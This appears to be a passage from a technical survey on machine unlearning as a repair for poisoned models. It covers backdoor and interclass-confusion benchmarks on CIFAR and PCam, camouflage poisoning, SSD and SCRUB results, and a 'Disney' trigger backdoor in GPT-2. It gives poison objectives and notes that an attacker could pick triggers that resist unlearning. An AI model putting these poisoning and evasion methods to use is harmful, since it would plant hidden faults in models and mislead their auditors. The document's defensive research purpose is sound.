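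Opposite labels on identical images would be easy to notice, and the exact cancellation doesn't carry over to ordinary neural networks. For these networks, Di and colleagues slightly alter correctly labelled images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They choose the changes so that training on these camouflage images moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the target with its correct label. A person checking the data would see ordinary pictures with the right labels.

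The CIFAR-10 experiments used poison and camouflage sets each equal to 0.6% of the training data, or about 300 images. When the poison worked on its own, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time in four network architectures and about 30% of the time in two others. Accuracy on ordinary validation images was between 81% and 87%, depending on the architecture, and adding or removing either set changed it very little. Each experiment was repeated only three to ten times, so the rates are rough. An attacker can also test attempts on his own computer and use one that works. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 90%.

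The attack is demanding because the attacker must be able to compute how the loss changes with a model's weights. In the main experiments he also knows the victim's architecture, although the samples worked against other architectures too.

The retrained model meets the privacy standard perfectly because it is the standard's reference model. In the terms of corrective unlearning, the manipulated set contains both the poison and the camouflage, and the deletion set contains only the camouflage. The developer has removed half of the manipulated data and made the model worse. This can happen because the attacker chose which half the developer would find, whereas Goel and colleagues assume that the developer finds a representative sample of the manipulated data. Corrected accuracy would reveal the damage, but only if the evaluator knew which image to test.

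### Three requirements for a test of unlearning

In a 2022 paper, Goel and colleagues set three requirements for a good test of unlearning. Any model that holds no information from the deletion set should be able to pass, even if it differs from the model that ordinary retraining would produce. Scores should be comparable across architectures and training procedures. The test should also detect patterns from the deleted data that affect the model's answers on unseen inputs. The table summarizes how they judged existing tests and their own.

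| Measure | Any fully unlearned model can pass | Comparable across training procedures | Covers unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to relearn the deleted samples | Yes | No | No |
| Distance from a retrained model's weights | No | No | Yes |
| Similarity to a retrained model's outputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Membership inference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Error after deleting random samples or a whole class | No | Yes | Yes |
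| Error after deleting the samples from interclass confusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Relearning time, for example, depends on the learning rate and on the loss at which the experimenter stops timing, so it means different things for different methods. Membership inference fails only the requirement about unseen inputs, which matters most for repair.

Their test meets the first requirement, that a randomly initialised network should pass, only if it counts targeted error rather than every mistake, so their own favourable verdict on it needs qualifying.

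### Why similar weights are not enough

The table lists weight distance as covering unseen inputs, but a theorem in the same paper shows that a small distance guarantees little. Two networks can have almost the same weights and test error, yet differ almost completely in robustness (keeping the correct answer under small changes to the input) and fairness (equal accuracy for different groups).

The proof constructs two linear networks with inputs of $m$ numbers. After the layers are multiplied together, the networks compute

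$$f_1(x) = c\,(x_1 + \dots + x_{m-1}), \qquad f_2(x) = f_1(x) + K x_m$$

and the sign of the result is the predicted class. They differ in a single weight in the first layer, which is zero in one network and tiny in the other. The later layers, identical in both, amplify this weight until $K$ outweighs all the other terms combined.

In the majority of the data, the last number $x_m$ is zero, so both networks are right. In a minority, with share β, it points to the wrong class. The network that ignores $x_m$ is still right, and the other is always wrong. A small change to $x_m$ also flips the second network's answer on any majority input. With β = 1%, the test errors are 0% and 1%. But under small changes to the inputs, the error is at most 1% for one network and at least 99% for the other, and accuracy on the minority is 100% against 0%. (The theorem and its proof disagree about which network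 is the fragile one, but the size of the gap is the same.)

The theorem rules out a general guarantee based on weights and test error, but it doesn't show that unlearning methods produce networks like these, which Goel and colleagues designed to be fragile. A backdoor is similar in practice, since the attacker's trigger changes the model's answer while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes.

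### Unlearning a network a few layers at a time

To compare tests experimentally, Goel and colleagues made models that had forgotten to different degrees. They took a 110-layer network and updated only the last 1, 10 or 50 layers on the data that remained after deletion, either retraining those layers from scratch or fine-tuning them for half as long. The earlier layers stayed frozen, so they kept whatever they had learned from the deleted samples. A good test should distinguish these models from a fully retrained one and show steady improvement as more layers are updated.

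The experiments used four kinds of deletion set: random samples, a whole class, samples with random false labels, and samples from interclass confusion. Each set had 4,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 400 on CIFAR-100. When a whole class was deleted, updating only the last layer was enough to match the retrained model on every measure, so methods that leave most of the network unchanged would pass that test. When random samples were deleted, the model with one updated layer scored almost the same as the one with ten.

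Interclass confusion gave the clearest differences. The table shows how many images the fine-tuned models still assigned to the other class of the pair. The deletion set contained every mislabelled image, so the retrained model is also the clean model.

| Model | CIFAR-10: deleted images, of 4,000 | CIFAR-10: new images, of 2,000 | CIFAR-100: deleted images, of 400 | CIFAR-100: new images, of 200 |
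|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 | 927 | 395 | 70 |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 1,226 | 335 | 325 | 57 |
| Last 50 layers fine-tuned | 569 | 229 | 86 | 36 |
| Fully retrained | 390 | 184 | 64 | 31 |

On CIFAR-10, the membership attack's accuracy fell from 58.7% after fine-tuning ten layers to 54.2% after fifty. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 78.0% to 58.2%. Confusion on new images fell too, as expected when all the mislabelled images are in the deletion set and fine-tuning each additional layer reduces both. The experiment shows that, in favourable conditions, an audit score can improve as a model is repaired, but the score alone does not measure how many new images of cats the model still misclassifies as dogs.

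Two other results in the paper show more clearly that a model can remember less about bad samples without being less damaged. Goel and colleagues trained some original models with early stopping, which ends training before the model fits every sample, or with CutMix, which trains on images pasted together from two sources. Both methods greatly reduced memorisation of the mislabelled images, but confusion on new images stayed about the same.

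In the other result, which used random false labels, the membership attack did no better than guessing, even though error on the deleted images showed clearly that the models had memorised them. The attack probably failed because it relied on high confidence in the correct class, and a model that has memorised a false label has low confidence in that class. With interclass confusion, the auditor can compare deleted and unseen images on a known wrong class, but random labels leave no single wrong class to use for this comparison.

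The paper also explains why erasing information may not be enough to repair a model. A model trained with half the cats and dogs mislabelled can hardly tell them apart. It would learn the difference from the correctly labelled half of the data, but a method that only removes information never uses it. Goel and colleagues conclude that a general unlearning method may need the ability to learn.

They don't specify what score a model must reach to pass their test, and they don't claim that passing proves complete unlearning. Once they had updated more than about half of the network, they could not tell whether the remaining information was gone or the test had stopped detecting it.

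### When the privacy standard is enough

A defender of the privacy standard can point out that most of these failures involve an incomplete deletion set. At α = 1, the standard's reference is clean retraining. A method whose models are indistinguishable from cleanly retrained ones must also match their accuracy on patched images, because otherwise the models could be told apart by testing them on those images.

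This argument is correct, and it also covers approximate indistinguishability. Averaging over the randomness in training, the definition implies

$$\text{error}_{\text{unlearned}} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{error}_{\text{clean}} + \delta$$

on the affected domain. Suppose clean retraining has an error of 12% and δ is zero. With ε = 0.1, the unlearned model's average error is at most 13.3%, which is close to full repair. With ε = 1 the limit is 33%, and once ε exceeds about 2.1 the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

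The argument also holds only if the training procedure is fixed. Goel and colleagues (2022) accept a model if it is indistinguishable from one produced by some procedure that uses only the remaining data. Random initialisation is such a procedure, so a useless network meets this looser standard even at α = 1.

The larger difficulty is that practical audits test only one consequence of indistinguishability, that deleted samples should look like unseen ones, and they test it only with particular attacks. A model can meet this condition and still give the attacker's label to every patched image, because the backdoor cancels out of the comparison at α = 1 as well. To use the defender's argument, a developer needs either a mathematical proof that ε is small or a test that compares the model's behaviour directly with that of a cleanly retrained model.

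### What stronger audits add

Recent audits have mostly become better at finding memorised samples. Naderloui and colleagues trained 90 shadow models and focused on samples that the original model had strongly memorised. On CIFAR-10, at a 1% false positive rate, their attack's true positive rate across four unlearning methods was on average about 12 times that of an attack that pools all samples. The choice of samples matters as much as the attack. The true positive rate of an earlier per-sample test on SCRUB rose from 1.1% to 8.6% when they replaced random samples from one class with strongly memorised ones.

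*SMI* (2026) reports another objection to audits that give only a yes or no for each sample, because approximate methods may remove only part of a sample's influence. Other audits also cover samples that the developer kept. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) uses likelihood ratios to identify these samples and finds that unlearning can expose them too.

The formal standard has also become easier to check. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses membership inference to calculate a minimum value for ε. This minimum was very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee, but often in the tens or higher for those without one. At ε = 10, some outcome can be about 22,000 times as likely under unlearning as under retraining, so the bound on error is too loose to be useful. A method with a high minimum may still repair the model, because the attack may be detecting memorised details that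 have no effect on new inputs. The analysis also covers only δ = 0, where a single rare event can make ε very large.

Naderloui and colleagues' most relevant addition for repair is a second test, separate from their privacy audit. It compares an unlearned model's output on a deleted sample with the outputs of retrained models, which never trained on that sample and never went through unlearning. One method they tested, ℓ1-sparse unlearning, removes the smallest weights and then fine-tunes on the remaining data. Their privacy attack on it was right 54% of the time, with a true positive rate of 1.4%, close to guessing. But the second test distinguished its outputs from those of retrained models 81% of the time, so the method was not equivalent to retraining even though it passed a strong privacy audit.

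They also found that unlearning lowered accuracy on samples nobody had asked to delete. On strongly memorised images that stayed in the CIFAR-10 training set, the retrained model was right 96% of the time, while the four unlearned models averaged 65%. On ordinary test images, the unlearned models scored 84% to 90%, much closer to the retrained model's 91%.

If every poisoned image is in the deletion set, comparing the unlearned model's outputs with those of a retrained model could expose a surviving backdoor, because the unlearned model would output "aeroplane" where the retrained one outputs "dog". The comparison would also penalise harmless differences, including answers that are better than the retrained model's. If the developer has missed 400 of the 500 poisoned images, the retrained model may also output "aeroplane", and an unlearned model that still has the backdoor will match it.

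## What happens when only part of the manipulated data has been found?

Earlier studies tested unlearning on poisoned or mislabelled samples but gave the unlearning method every bad sample. In 2024, Goel and colleagues published a benchmark in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that was the first to vary how many of these samples the method receives.

### The design

The benchmark uses three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PCam. Both manipulations, the backdoor and interclass confusion, are applied to the two CIFAR datasets, but only the backdoor is applied to PCam. PCam contains scans of lymph node tissue, which the model has to check for metastatic cancer. In the main experiments, Goel and colleagues manipulated 1% of the training data, except for confusion on CIFAR-10, where they needed 10% to see clear effects. They trained a small network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 and a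 much larger one, WideResNet-28x10, on CIFAR-100 and PCam.

They then drew the deletion set at random from the manipulated set, varying the identified fraction from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and tested five methods on it: retraining without the deletion set, fine-tuning, SCRUB, Bad Teacher and SSD. They used three random seeds and scored the models on unseen test images. Three runs are enough to establish the large differences they found, but not to rank two methods that score a point or two apart.

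Retraining repeated the original training procedure of 4,000 steps (6,000 on CIFAR-100), with 512 images per step. Fine-tuning, SCRUB and Bad Teacher updated the damaged model for 1,000 steps.

### A few missed poisons restore the backdoor

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, retraining without the deletion set did not improve corrected accuracy on backdoored inputs until the developer had found about 80% of the poisoned images. A developer who finds 250 of 500 poisoned images, removes them and retrains from scratch therefore gets a model about as vulnerable as the old one.

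The number of poisoned images she has missed helps to explain this:

$$|S_m \setminus S_f| = (1-\alpha)\,|S_m|$$

With 500 poisoned images and α = 0.8, the developer has missed 100. That is only 0.2% of the remaining training data, but a batch of 512 images then contains one of them on average, so the new model trains on a patched "aeroplane" about 4,000 times. Goel and colleagues got similar results in experiments where the whole manipulated set was 100 images. After finding 80% of the poison, the developer is in the same position as if the attacker had planted only 100 images and she had found none.

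This suggests that 80% is not a fixed threshold. If the attacker had planted 1,000 images, the developer would have to find 90% of them to bring the number missed down to 100. The number of poisoned images that a network can tolerate probably also depends on the trigger, the network and the length of training, so a developer working on another system can't assume that finding 80% or 90% will be enough.

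The result has held up in a second set of experiments. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) repeated the backdoor half of the benchmark with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images. It reports accuracy on patched images as a percentage of what clean retraining achieves. The damaged models averaged 18%. Retraining averaged 41% over the ten identified fractions, but about 34% without the case in which the developer had found everything, where it scored 99.99%. When the developer had found just one poisoned image, retraining scored 19%, almost no improvement.

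### Confused classes recover gradually

For interclass confusion, by contrast, retraining, fine-tuning and SCRUB improved steadily as more of the mislabelled data was identified, but they came close to a full repair only once a large part of it had been found.

The labels that remain in the training data suggest why. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 2,500 of the 5,000 cats have the label "dog". Removing a fraction α of these leaves 2,500 correctly labelled cats and 2,500(1 − α) mislabelled ones, so the share of the remaining cats with the wrong label is

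$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

The table compares this share with the number of patched images that remain in the backdoor experiment, where the manipulated set has 500 images.

| Identified fraction α | Remaining cats with the label "dog" | Remaining patched images | Patched images with the label "aeroplane" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | All |
| 0.2 | 44% | 400 | All |
| 0.5 | 33% | 250 | All |
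| 0.8 | 17% | 100 | All |
| 0.9 | 9% | 50 | All |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0 | None left |

Each mislabelled cat that the developer removes increases the majority of correctly labelled cats, and the retrained model can learn from that majority. But every patched image that remains in the training data is labelled "aeroplane", so the model never sees a patched dog labelled as a dog. Finding more of the poisoned images only reduces the number of times the model sees the false rule, and the rule is easy to learn.

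A developer who has found half of the swapped labels can expect some benefit from retraining, but one who has found half of the backdoored images should expect very little. Averaging the results for the two manipulations would hide this difference.

### Methods that train on the remaining data

Fine-tuning has the same weakness as retraining because it uses the same contaminated data. At α = 0.8, the missed poisons appear about 1,000 times during the 1,000 fine-tuning steps, and the model already has the backdoor when fine-tuning starts.

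SCRUB tries to remove what the model learned from the deletion set by raising the model's loss on it, but in the benchmark it did this only in the first 200 of its 1,000 steps, which is the recommended schedule. In its preservation steps, whenever a missed poison appears in a batch, the model relearns the patch from both the given label and the damaged model's output. On the backdoor, SCRUB worked well only when a large fraction of the poisons had been identified, and only with particular settings.

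Bad Teacher has a further problem, which finding more of the poison cannot solve. A model that imitates a random network on a patched dog spreads its confidence more or less arbitrarily over the ten classes, but a repaired model should be confident that the image shows a dog. Goel and colleagues point out that making outputs random on these images conflicts directly with making them correct. If the developer has missed some poisons, the method also trains the model to copy the original model's answer, "aeroplane", on those, so no patched image trains it to give the correct label. A privacy method can reasonably aim for uncertainty on deleted samples, since an uncertain answer reveals little about them.

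Bad Teacher accordingly performed poorly on both manipulations at every tested fraction of identified data. But *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, which reuses the benchmark, reports that Bad Teacher outperformed the paper's new method in the CIFAR-100 poisoning experiments. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 result. The argument about random outputs explains why Bad Teacher should perform poorly, but how badly it does may depend on how researchers run it.

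### SSD needs only a tenth of the poison

SSD was the exception, because it restored accuracy on backdoored images when the developer had found only 10% of the poison, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. That was 50 images in the main CIFAR experiments. Trends were similar when 100 images were manipulated and 10% was ten images. But Schoepf and colleagues found that SSD had no effect when the deletion set contained a single image.

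The method starts by estimating the importance of each weight. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) gives the formula for the importance of weight $\theta_i$ to a data set $S$:

$$F_i(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The derivative measures how much the loss on one sample changes when the weight changes slightly, and the formula averages its square over all samples. SSD then computes a ratio for each weight:

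$$r_i = \frac{F_i(S_f)}{F_i(S_{tr})}$$

A high ratio means that the weight is far more important for the deletion set than for the training data in general. If $r_i$ exceeds a threshold τ, SSD multiplies the weight by κ/$r_i$, where κ sets the strength of the dampening. If κ/$r_i$ is above 1, SSD leaves the weight unchanged. With τ and κ both at 10, for example, a weight with a ratio of 20 is halved, and one with a ratio of 800 shrinks to about 1% of its original size.

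Missed poisons interfere little with this procedure. They are part of $S_{tr}$, so they raise the denominator for the weights that detect the patch, but Schoepf and colleagues note that averaging over the whole training set dilutes their influence. SSD also has no training steps, so the model has no chance to relearn the backdoor. In their results, SSD averaged 83% of the accuracy of clean retraining over all ten identified fractions, close to the 86% it reached when the developer had found all the poisons.

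Whether 83% counts as removing the backdoor depends on the evaluator's threshold. It is about twice the average for retraining but below the threshold that Goel and colleagues suggest, which is 90% of clean retraining. The results also varied widely between settings, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so SSD met that threshold in some experiments and missed it in others.

SSD also lowered retained accuracy by 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 points on CIFAR-100, while the other four methods kept it roughly level. The CIFAR-10 drop means about 89 more mistakes per 1,000 ordinary images. If SSD restored 70 points of accuracy on patched images, overall accuracy would improve only when more than about 11% of all inputs had the patch, which is far more than most attackers would need. A developer might still accept the loss if the mistakes an attacker causes are much more dangerous than ordinary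 ones, as they would be with stop signs.

Schoepf and colleagues, who also created SSD, consider it too unreliable for practical use because retained accuracy dropped by as much as 20 points in some of the 2024 experiments. They suspect this was partly due to how SSD's settings were chosen for the benchmark. They trace the general loss of accuracy to errors in the importance estimates. If SSD wrongly estimates that a weight has almost no importance to the training data, the denominator is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large, and SSD shrinks a weight that the model needs for ordinary images.

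### Why SSD fails on confused classes

On interclass confusion, SSD never improved on the damaged model, whether the developer had found some or all of the mislabelled images. None of the combinations of settings that Goel and colleagues tried helped.

They explain the two results by where the damage is in the network. A few weights can produce most of a backdoor's effect, and in the backdoored network their importance ratios reached about 800, so SSD had clear targets. The effect of interclass confusion is spread over many weights that also process correctly labelled images, and the ratios in that network stayed below 200.

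The amount of manipulated data may account for part of this gap. On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled images made up 10% of the training data and the backdoor images 1%, so the mislabelled images raised the denominator of the ratio much more. But on CIFAR-100 both manipulations covered 1%, and SSD still failed on confusion, so the difference in size cannot explain the whole gap.

Another likely reason is that SSD only shrinks weights, which can't teach the model a difference between cats and dogs that it never properly learned. Fine-tuning and SCRUB do train on correctly labelled cats and dogs, and both improved as the mislabelled ones disappeared from the data.

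Schoepf and colleagues draw a different conclusion, and left swapped labels out of their experiments as a poor fit for unlearning. They argue that a model must memorise each mislabelled image separately, so the images have nothing in common that a method could find from a sample and remove. This is plausible when swapped labels are rare, but it doesn't fit the main experiments, where the model confused cats and dogs in images it had never seen, so it had learned something general from the false labels. Their position also limits the problem to cases where the developer knows the kind of manipulation. A developer who has identified a visible trigger might reasonably choose SSD, but one who has only a set of bad samples cannot tell in advance whether SSD will repair the model or just make it less accurate.

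### Forgetting is easier to mistake for repair with two classes

SCRUB did well against the backdoor on PCam, unlike on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attacker's label in PCam is class zero, meaning tissue without metastatic cancer, so a working backdoor makes the model miss cancer in any scan with the patch.

Goel and colleagues attribute the good result to the number of classes. SCRUB pushes the model away from the false label on the deletion set. On CIFAR-10, when the model stops predicting "aeroplane" for a patched image of a dog, eight of the nine remaining labels are still wrong. PCam has only two labels, so a model that stops predicting the false one for a cancer scan predicts the correct one instead.

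This accounts for the scans that do show cancer. On a patched scan of healthy tissue, though, class zero is correct, so a model that had only learned to avoid class zero would get every such scan wrong. If half of the test scans show cancer, that model would have a corrected accuracy of 50%, the same as one with a working backdoor. To score well on both kinds of scan, SCRUB has to weaken the effect of the patch just enough that the model classifies scans by their tissue again. Its success is therefore real, but the two-class task gave it an advantage that it would not have with ten or a hundred classes.

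Many practical classifiers, such as malware and fraud detectors, have two classes, so the PCam result may be useful to the people who run them. It is weak evidence that SCRUB would repair a model with more classes. An evaluator who tests a new method only on two-class problems could easily overestimate it.

### Damage that appears only on the training images

Goel and colleagues' smallest experiment on CIFAR-100 used 100 mislabelled maples and oaks, and the damage hardly showed on new images. Most methods left the model misclassifying the mislabelled training images when the developer had found only a small part of them.

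CIFAR-100 has 500 training images of each kind of tree. With nine correct labels for every wrong one, the network can learn the true difference between the trees and memorise the exceptions. But in a backdoor of the same size, 100 patched images are enough to make the false rule work on new inputs. The same number of bad samples can therefore cause either a general fault or individual errors, depending on whether the rest of the data contradicts them.

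Errors on individual training samples matter if the model will encounter those samples again. For example, an attacker might get 100 of his own malicious programs into a malware detector's training data with the label "harmless", and care only that the detector lets those 100 through. Testing the detector on new samples would not reveal the problem before or after unlearning. Goel and colleagues therefore recommend checking unseen inputs and manipulated training samples separately, especially when the manipulated set is small.

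After SSD, the backdoored model gave the correct label to most of the poisoned images it had trained on, including those the developer had missed. She could use these labels to correct the false ones instead of discarding the images, provided she checked a sample by hand.

### Other triggers, other data and unlucky samples

The benchmark covers two simple manipulations of image classifiers. Goel and colleagues saw little reason to add harder ones when existing methods already failed on these. This reasoning is sound for the finding that retraining without the deletion set doesn't always repair a model, since failure on one simple backdoor is enough to establish it. The reasoning doesn't extend to SSD's success, which could depend on the particular trigger.

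Schoepf and colleagues tested this with two more triggers. One adds faint sine waves to the whole image, and the other puts the patch in a random corner. They used a vision transformer, a different type of network from those in the 2024 benchmark, and Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. They also chose SSD's settings with their own method instead of the benchmark's. The table shows accuracy on triggered images as a percentage of the accuracy achieved by clean retraining, averaged over identified fractions from 0.1 to 1.0 and three sizes of manipulated set.

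| Trigger | Damaged model | Retraining without the deletion set | SSD | Retained accuracy lost by SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch in a fixed corner | 13% | 26% | 86% | 4.7 points |
| Sine waves over the whole image | 14% | 26% | 29% | 0.2 points |
| Patch in a random corner | 56% | 65% | 75% | 12.4 points |

Retraining again did little, so the finding extends to a different network and different triggers. SSD did well only with the fixed patch. Against the sine waves it was hardly better than retraining, and with the moving patch it improved accuracy on triggered images by 18 points but lost 12 points on other images. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that a trigger is harder to remove when it blends into the image than when it occupies a separate part of it. An attacker who expects the developer to use SSD could choose a trigger that SSD removes poorly. Goel and colleagues leave attackers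 who adapt to the unlearning method for future work.

There is less evidence outside image classification. Kolipaka et al. study the problem in graph neural networks, where a manipulated item can also damage the model's answers on items linked to it. This makes the affected domain harder to identify than it is with patched photographs.

SSD's success when only a tenth of the manipulated data has been found also depends on the benchmark's assumption that the deletion set is representative of all the manipulated data. Suppose an attacker uses a white patch on one website and a black patch on another, and a tip-off leads the developer to only the first. SSD could find the weights that respond to the white patch and leave the black patch working as a trigger. The found images would contain no information about the black patch, even if they made up half of the manipulated data.

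If the deletion set included some clean images, retraining would lose a few good samples and the model would hardly suffer. SCRUB, however, would push the model away from correct answers on those images, and SSD might dampen weights that matter for them. A developer therefore needs to be surer that each deleted sample is manipulated when using SCRUB or SSD than when retraining.

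## If every manipulated sample is found, do privacy audits and repair tests agree?

The experiments on partly identified data don't show whether unlearning would work if the developer found every manipulated sample. In that case, a method that matched retraining would pass both a privacy audit and a repair test. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned sample. Most of the methods appeared to succeed in a standard privacy audit, but none removed the effects of every kind of poison.

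### A test in four steps

The experimenter adds poison to a clean training set, trains a model on it, and measures how strongly the poison affects the model. She then gives all the poisoned samples to an unlearning method and repeats the measurement. Without the first measurement, the second would be hard to interpret, because a model that shows no trace of the poison after unlearning may never have shown any.

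Each unlearning method could use up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. Pawelczyk and colleagues set this limit because unlearning is pointless if it takes about as much compute as retraining, and they consider 10% generous for large models. Their image model, a ResNet-18, was trained for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, so unlearning could take ten. Their language model was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They fine-tuned it for ten passes on 25,000 IMDb film reviews to classify each as positive or negative, and allowed one pass for unlearning. They averaged most results over eight runs for images and five for text.

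Four of the eight methods are familiar: fine-tuning (which the paper calls gradient descent), gradient ascent, SCRUB and SSD. Noisy fine-tuning adds random noise to each update. NegGrad+ combines fine-tuning on the remaining data with gradient ascent on the deletion set. CFk and EUk change only the network's final layers, here the last three. CFk fine-tunes these layers, while EUk retrains them from scratch.

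### Four kinds of poison

The targeted attack makes the model give a chosen false label to one particular test image. The attacker takes training images that really belong to the false class and alters each pixel value slightly, by at most 16. He picks the changes $\Delta_i$ to minimise

$$1-\cos\left(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_{target},y_{adv}),\;\sum_i \nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i)\right)$$

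The first gradient gives the direction the weights would move if the model trained on the target image with the false label $y_{adv}$. The second gives the direction the altered images move them. When the two directions match, training on the altered images teaches the model the false label for the target image, even though that image isn't in the training data. Every poisoned image keeps its correct label, as do the camouflage samples of Di and colleagues.

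For GPT-2, the experimenters used a backdoor triggered by the word "Disney". They changed the answers on the 355 training reviews that contain the word.

For indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker starts from a set of bad weights, $\theta_{low}$, and alters the poison images to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\,g_{clean}(\theta_{low})+g_{poison}(\theta_{low})\right\|^2$$

where the two terms are the gradients from the clean and the poisoned data. If they cancel, training that arrives at the bad weights has no reason to leave them. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how much the attacker could change the images, and concede that such an attack may be unrealistic.

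The fourth kind, Gaussian poison, adds random noise to training samples without changing their labels. It hardly affects accuracy, but it is meant to leave a mark in the model that the experimenter can look for afterwards.

### Poison that damages every input

Indiscriminate poisoning is the simplest case to score because the affected domain contains every input. Corrected accuracy therefore equals overall accuracy, and no inputs are left for measuring retained accuracy. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set after ten passes of unlearning. The last two columns give the share of lost accuracy that each method recovered.

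| Model | 750 poisons | 1,250 poisons | Recovered, 750 | Recovered, 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | 81.67% | 69.62% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 87.71% | 86.69% | 80% | 87% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 84.15% | 50% | 74% |
| CFk | 71.20% | 63.80% | Accuracy fell | Accuracy fell |
| EUk | 49.90% | 43.26% | Accuracy fell | Accuracy fell |
| Clean retraining | 89.24% | 89.24% | 100% | 100% |

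With 750 poisons, fine-tuning came within 1.5 points of clean retraining and was still improving after ten passes. SCRUB recovered half of the damage at 750 poisons and about three quarters at 1,250, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it "completely fails" against this attack. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing.

A threshold of 90% of the clean retrained model's score would be useless here, because that is 80.3%, and the model damaged by 750 poisoned samples already scores 81.67% before unlearning.

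The results for CFk and EUk suggest which layers the poison damaged. After Gaussian poisoning, EUk with the same compute produced a model with 88.8% accuracy, so ten passes are normally enough to retrain three layers. The score of 49.90% probably means that indiscriminate poison had damaged the earlier layers, which EUk does not change.

### Poison aimed at particular inputs

In a targeted attack the affected domain is a single image, so each attack gives the evaluator only one yes-or-no result. Many attacks also fail, which leaves nothing to repair. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried 100 random targets and fooled the model on fewer than 30. If a method repaired half of 29 successful attacks, the standard error of its score would be about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a method hardly works, but not to rank two methods that do moderately well.

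Fine-tuning, CFk and EUk kept the model's ordinary accuracy but repaired few or none of the targets. A developer who looked only at test accuracy would have approved all three. Gradient ascent undid some of the targeted attacks, but accuracy on other images fell by well over 10 points.

By contrast, fine-tuning did best against the indiscriminate attack. Fine-tuning on ordinary clean images keeps training the model on the task that indiscriminate poison damages, but it does little to change the model's prediction for one unusual image that never appears in training.

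None of the six methods compared in the paper removed the "Disney" backdoor from GPT-2. Only 58 reviews in the test set contain the word, so one review changes the score by 1.7 points. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the attack would have been stronger if the model had read more than the first 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each input.

On this task, EUk had an accuracy of 0% and a "poison success" of 100%. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that retraining GPT-2's last layers from scratch destroyed its ability to generate text, which requires choosing each token from 50,257 possibilities. A model in this state is unlikely to give the attacker's answer every time, so the measure probably counts any wrong answer as a success for the attack. This fits the paper's description of it as a misclassification rate. If so, poison success equals 100% minus corrected accuracy, which is the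 better measure of repair. Readers could take the name "poison success" to mean that an attacker still controls the model, when it may simply have stopped working.

### The standard audit could not detect the poison in the first place

Pawelczyk and colleagues first audited privacy with a simple attack that flags samples with a low loss. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack's true positive rate was also close to 1% on most of the unlearned models, so those models would have passed the audit.

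Even before unlearning, the attack could not distinguish the deleted samples from unseen ones at low false positive rates, although the model had trained on the deleted samples. The second step of the four-step test would have exposed this. An auditor who skips that step will credit the unlearning method with a result caused by her own weak attack.

This is evidence against one low-compute audit, not against membership inference in general. Likelihood-ratio attacks are much more sensitive, but Pawelczyk and colleagues wanted a test that needs only one training run, so they designed the Gaussian poison.

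### Deriving the Gaussian score

The experimenter adds noise $\xi$ to a training image and stores a copy of the noise. Each value in $\xi$ comes independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon_p$. After training, she takes the original image without the noise and computes $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest. She then computes

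$$I=\frac{g\cdot\xi}{\varepsilon_p\,\|g\|}$$

If the model never trained on this noise, $g$ is independent of $\xi$. The product $g\cdot\xi$ is then a weighted sum of independent normal values, with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon_p\|g\|$. Dividing it by that standard deviation gives $I$, which therefore has a standard normal distribution.

If the model trained on the noisy image, training has lowered the loss on that image. The loss should therefore tend to fall in the direction of $\xi$, which makes $I$ negative on average. The Gaussian score is the average of $I$ over all the poisoned samples. One of the paper's plots shows negative averages, and another shows the same numbers without the minus sign. Only the distance from zero matters, so the figures below are positive.

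In the experiments, training shifted the distribution of $I$ by some amount μ and hardly changed its spread. The auditor's task is then to tell a normal distribution centred on μ from one centred on zero. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, her best true positive rate at a given false positive rate is

$$\text{TPR}=1-\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR})-\mu\right)$$

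For a false positive rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, so she flags every sample that scores above 2.33. With 750 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the shift was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 after noisy fine-tuning:

$$1-\Phi(2.33-0.346)\approx 2.4\%,\qquad 1-\Phi(2.33-0.234)\approx 1.8\%$$

Noisy fine-tuning had removed about a third of the shift.

These rates are low because a single score is very noisy. An auditor who flagged images with a score of 2.33 or more would miss about 98% of the deleted ones. But the average over 750 images has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{750}$, or 0.037, so a shift of 0.234 is more than six standard errors from zero. She can be confident that the model still depends on the deleted noise, although she can hardly identify any individual image.

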